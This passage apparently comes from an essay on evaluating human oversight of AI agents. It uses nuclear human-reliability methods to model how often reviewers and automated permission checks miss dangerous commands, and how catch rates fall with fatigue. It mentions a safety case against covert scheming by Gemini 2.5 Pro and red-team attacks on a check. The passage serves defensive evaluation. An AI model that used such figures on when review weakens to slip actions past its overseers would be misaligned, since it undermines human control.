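Here *a* is the degree of dependence. THERP offers five levels: zero, low (5%), moderate (about 14%), high (50%) and complete (100%). The choice matters most when both people are good at finding faults. If two checkers each miss 1% of faults, they would both miss 1 fault in 10,000 with zero dependence, about 6 with low dependence and about 50 with high dependence.

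Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, point out that these percentages never had a documented basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but engineers have used them unchanged for more than four decades. Yang and Park rearrange the formula so that researchers can calculate *a* from experimental counts:

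$$a = \frac{m - wk}{w(1 - k)}$$

The first party failed *w* times, and both failed *m* times. In the permission-prompt trial, with the automated check as the first party, *w* is 116, *m* is 110 and *k* is the testers' overall miss rate of 86.4%. This gives a dependence of 62%, a little above THERP's "high" level, but with so few cases it could be anywhere from about 20% to 86%. A dependence of 62% would raise the joint miss rate of Radpour's tired person and AI from 15% to 24%.

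The result is sensitive to *k*. Yang and Park tested the formula on student operators of a simplified reactor simulator and found dependence ranging from 20% to 100% across eight pairs of actions, with only 12 to 16 trials per pair. They set *k* to SPAR-H's value of one in a thousand, although the students failed some steps up to a third of the time. For one pair, using the second step's observed failure rate would cut the estimate from 53% to about 30%. They chose the low baseline because the observed rates already include some dependence. The true figure therefore probably lies between these two estimates. They describe the analysis as preliminary.

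#### Predictions against real crews

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission helped organise a large test of these methods, published in 2014 as *The International HRA Empirical Study*. Fourteen licensed crews handled emergencies in a full-scale reactor simulator in Halden, Norway. Thirteen teams of analysts predicted how often crews would fail at particular tasks, without knowing the results.

The analysts' predictions typically differed by a factor of about ten in one kind of accident and up to a hundred in the other, even after the organisers set aside the highest and lowest prediction for each task. The analysts also tended to underestimate failure on the hardest tasks. When the radiation indicators had also failed, half of the crews did not identify and isolate a ruptured steam generator in time, but one team of analysts had predicted a failure rate of 2%. That team had assumed that crews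 following the emergency procedures needed no further diagnosis, but the crews still had to work out what was happening as they went. An evaluator who assumes that a checklist removes the need for judgement could make the same mistake.

The dependence formula erred in the other direction. In one scenario, seven of ten crews failed to start emergency cooling before the steam generators ran dry. Most analysts used THERP's approach to predict whether those crews would fail again, and their estimates were too pessimistic. One analyst put the chance of a second failure at 31%, but all seven crews started the cooling before the core was damaged. Even if 31% were right, all seven would succeed about 7% of the time, so this one miss could have been bad luck. A better explanation for the general pattern is that crews learned more as the situation worsened. Analysts using the NRC's newer method accordingly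 examine how a first failure changes the circumstances of later actions. A reviewer who learns that the automated check has missed something may likewise look harder at the next command.

As a group, the predictions were better at ranking tasks by difficulty than at estimating failure rates. In the steam generator scenarios, the range of predictions mostly fell as tasks became easier, although many individual teams ranked the tasks wrongly. The comparison is limited by the small sample, since with ten crews and no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 17%. It was also hard to separate the effects of a bad method from those of applying a method badly in the NRC study. *The U.S. HRA Empirical Study* (Forester, Liao and colleagues, 2016), a follow-up with crews in an American simulator, was planned so that several teams would use the same method. Evaluators of AI oversight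 could take a similar precaution by having two teams separately choose a simulated reviewer's weaknesses and comparing the results.

### Is a simulated tired reviewer worth having?

The most obvious objection to simulating degraded reviewers is that invented parameters give false precision, and the nuclear record supports it. Experienced analysts with detailed descriptions of the task disagreed by a factor of ten or more. A model of a tired code reviewer is based on much less evidence, so a result such as "42% of dangerous actions escape" looks like a measurement when it mostly reflects the modeller's choice of curve.

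But leaving the reviewer out of the model also sets a parameter, because it assumes an ideal reviewer with a catch rate of 100%. That value has less support than almost any other. A safety argument can depend heavily on similar assumptions. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examines a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. In it, Google DeepMind argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. One premise was that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, so an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so.

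The reviewers found no case studies or other empirical evidence for that premise, and offered two counterexamples. In 2012, a faulty software deployment at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. Both cases show that ordinary controls can let a single disastrous change through, but they were accidents, so they are weak evidence of how well companies detect deliberate harm.

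The better answer to the charge of false precision is to use the model to decide what to measure next, rather than to predict what share of dangerous actions will escape. In the filter example, the filter needs to keep about 65% of dangerous actions if the reviewer's performance declines as assumed, and the choice depends on whether that decline is real.

#### Worst-case bounds

An evaluator could avoid modelling people by assuming that the reviewer catches nothing. If the automated check alone keeps the escape rate below the limit, and the reviewer can only add blocks, the system passes regardless of what the reviewer does. This argument is sound, and an evaluator should try it first because it takes no extra work.

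The bound stops working when the system cannot pass without a reviewer. With a catch rate of zero, the reviewer catches nothing in either the full queue or the filtered queue, so the bound cannot help anyone choose between them. A bound meant to be pessimistic may also be too optimistic. The NRC study found that no method was consistently conservative, including simple ones that regulators had used as cautious screening tools. A modeller who picks a "pessimistic" fatigue curve may still be too optimistic about a difficult task, as some analysts in the study were. A useless reviewer can also do harm, as in the confirmation design, where one who approves everything cancels the whole benefit of the check.

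#### Measuring people directly

If the parameters are the problem, researchers could measure them by planting faults. A measured catch rate is certainly better than a simulated one for the design and reviewers tested.

If the decline is as steep as the trial suggests, a pilot with about 200 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 17% to 5%. Each person would see one planted command, about half of them early in the session and the rest late, and all should complete the same number of prompts. Turan proposes a study of this kind to replace the assumed curve with one fitted to real reviewers.

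A team cannot repeat the study for every design it might build. Five filters, three queue lengths and two screens make thirty combinations, which would take 6,000 people at 200 per combination. It makes more sense to measure a few conditions, use a model to compare the rest, and then test the most promising design on people again. A simulated reviewer made from a language model would itself need to be compared with people before it could be used this way.

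#### Leaving the job to software

The joint counts are a strong argument for automated checks, and developers can improve software faster than they can improve people. In a two-week pilot, the AI safety company Apollo Research tested the check with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic strengthened it in response. According to Anthropic, the miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a hidden test set, the revised check caught about half of the attacks the original had missed, and missed about 2% of those the original had caught.

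These results justify using software for routine commands, but they provide much less support for removing people from every decision. The trial's clearly dangerous commands were an easy test for the check, and a project's owner may know that a folder is irreplaceable even when nothing in the command shows it. People also remain the main check in many organisations. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems by Pan and colleagues, in which 74% relied primarily on human evaluation. The operators of such systems need to know how well their human evaluators perform, even if they plan to replace some of them.

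Keeping a reviewer in name only is worse than either option. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls this "fictional human oversight", where a person formally supervises the system but cannot in practice judge it independently. An organisation may then take risks that it would avoid if it knew nobody was checking.

#### The cost of pessimism

A simulation with a degraded reviewer can help find better ways to use real reviewers, but it can also make them look useless when the problem is how their job is set up. Anyone who took the late-session catch rate of 5% as a fixed fact about people would naturally stop asking them to review actions. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* suggests dividing long tasks among several overseers in shifts. In the filter example, two people who each read 50 of the 100 prompts would catch 17% of the dangerous actions if the decline is real,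 compared with 13.6% for one person with the filter. The second person costs more, but no dangerous action bypasses review.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* also recommends that people who benefit from approving an agent's work should not oversee it. Developers approving commands in their own projects have that conflict, since every refusal delays their work. A catch rate measured on them may therefore underestimate how much a separate reviewer could catch, although that reviewer would know less about the project.

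Human review can be worthwhile even with a low catch rate if people read the commands where danger is concentrated. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous and a person reads everything the check allows. At the trial's rates, the person would stop one additional dangerous command for about every 175,000 commands, which is nearly 500 hours of reading at ten seconds each. If half of the dangerous commands are among the 2% that affect live systems, reading only those 2% would take about 20 hours per catch. Spending 20 hours to save a company's customer database is reasonable, and the person might also catch a larger share of dangerous commands when they are less rare.

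The pessimism of the degraded case is a problem mainly when an evaluator reports that case alone. If the evaluator also reports the ideal and measured cases, readers can see how much an organisation could gain by improving the reviewer's working conditions.

### What an evaluation should report

SPAR-H's three levels of performance suggest a simple format. An evaluation of oversight should give the escape rate with an ideal reviewer, with reviewers as measured, and with reviewers in a degraded state that could plausibly occur. For the designs above, the results would look like this:

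| Design | Ideal reviewer | Reviewers in the trial | Reviewers after 50 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check alone | 11.0% | 11.0% (9% to 13%) | 11.0% |
| Either can block | 0% | 10.4% (9% to 12%) | 6% to 11% |
| Person confirms each block | 11.0% | 87.0% (85% to 89%) | 95% or more |

The ranges in the middle column cover only chance variation in a sample of 1,053. They don't include the much larger uncertainty about whether paid testers resemble people working on their own projects. An evaluator should therefore add results for other plausible catch rates, such as the 46% to 59% escape rate for a confirmation step with warned reviewers.

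The range for "either can block" in the last column is wide because Anthropic has not published joint counts for late prompts. The escape rate would be 11% if the check also caught all of the 5% that people caught, and 6% if it missed all of them. With the overlap seen in the whole trial, it would be about 10.8%. Evaluators can avoid this ambiguity by publishing how many faults each party caught alone, how many both caught and how many neither caught, at each stage of the session.

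The report should also include false alarms and the amount of human work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* points to two systems in Scale AI's READY evaluation whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed people to review 39.2% of its cases and the other 29.6%. READY assumed that clinicians were equally accurate at every workload, so if the extra reviews tire them, the gap would be wider in practice.

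A reviewer's rejection also has to stop the action. According to Gaube and colleagues, effective error detection depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and how well the available interventions work. The escape-rate formula handles the last factor only by assuming that every rejection succeeds. If a reviewer rejects 84% of faults but one rejection in ten comes too late, the system stops about 76% of faults. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* recommends that organisations define measurable override routes and set a minimum review budget for safety-critical decisions. An evaluator could use that budget as the workload in the simulation, then check the logs to see whether reviewers actually get it.

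The report should also give the catch rate at which the decision would change. Under a rule that no more than 15% of dangerous commands may escape, the check alone passes in every column, and so does the design in which either party can block. The confirmation design passes only if reviewers catch at least 95.5% of the commands that the check correctly flags. The testers were so far below that figure that a precise fatigue curve isn't needed. But if a design required a catch rate of only 50%, warned reviewers might fall on either side of it, and the evaluator would have to measure their catch rate before approving the system.
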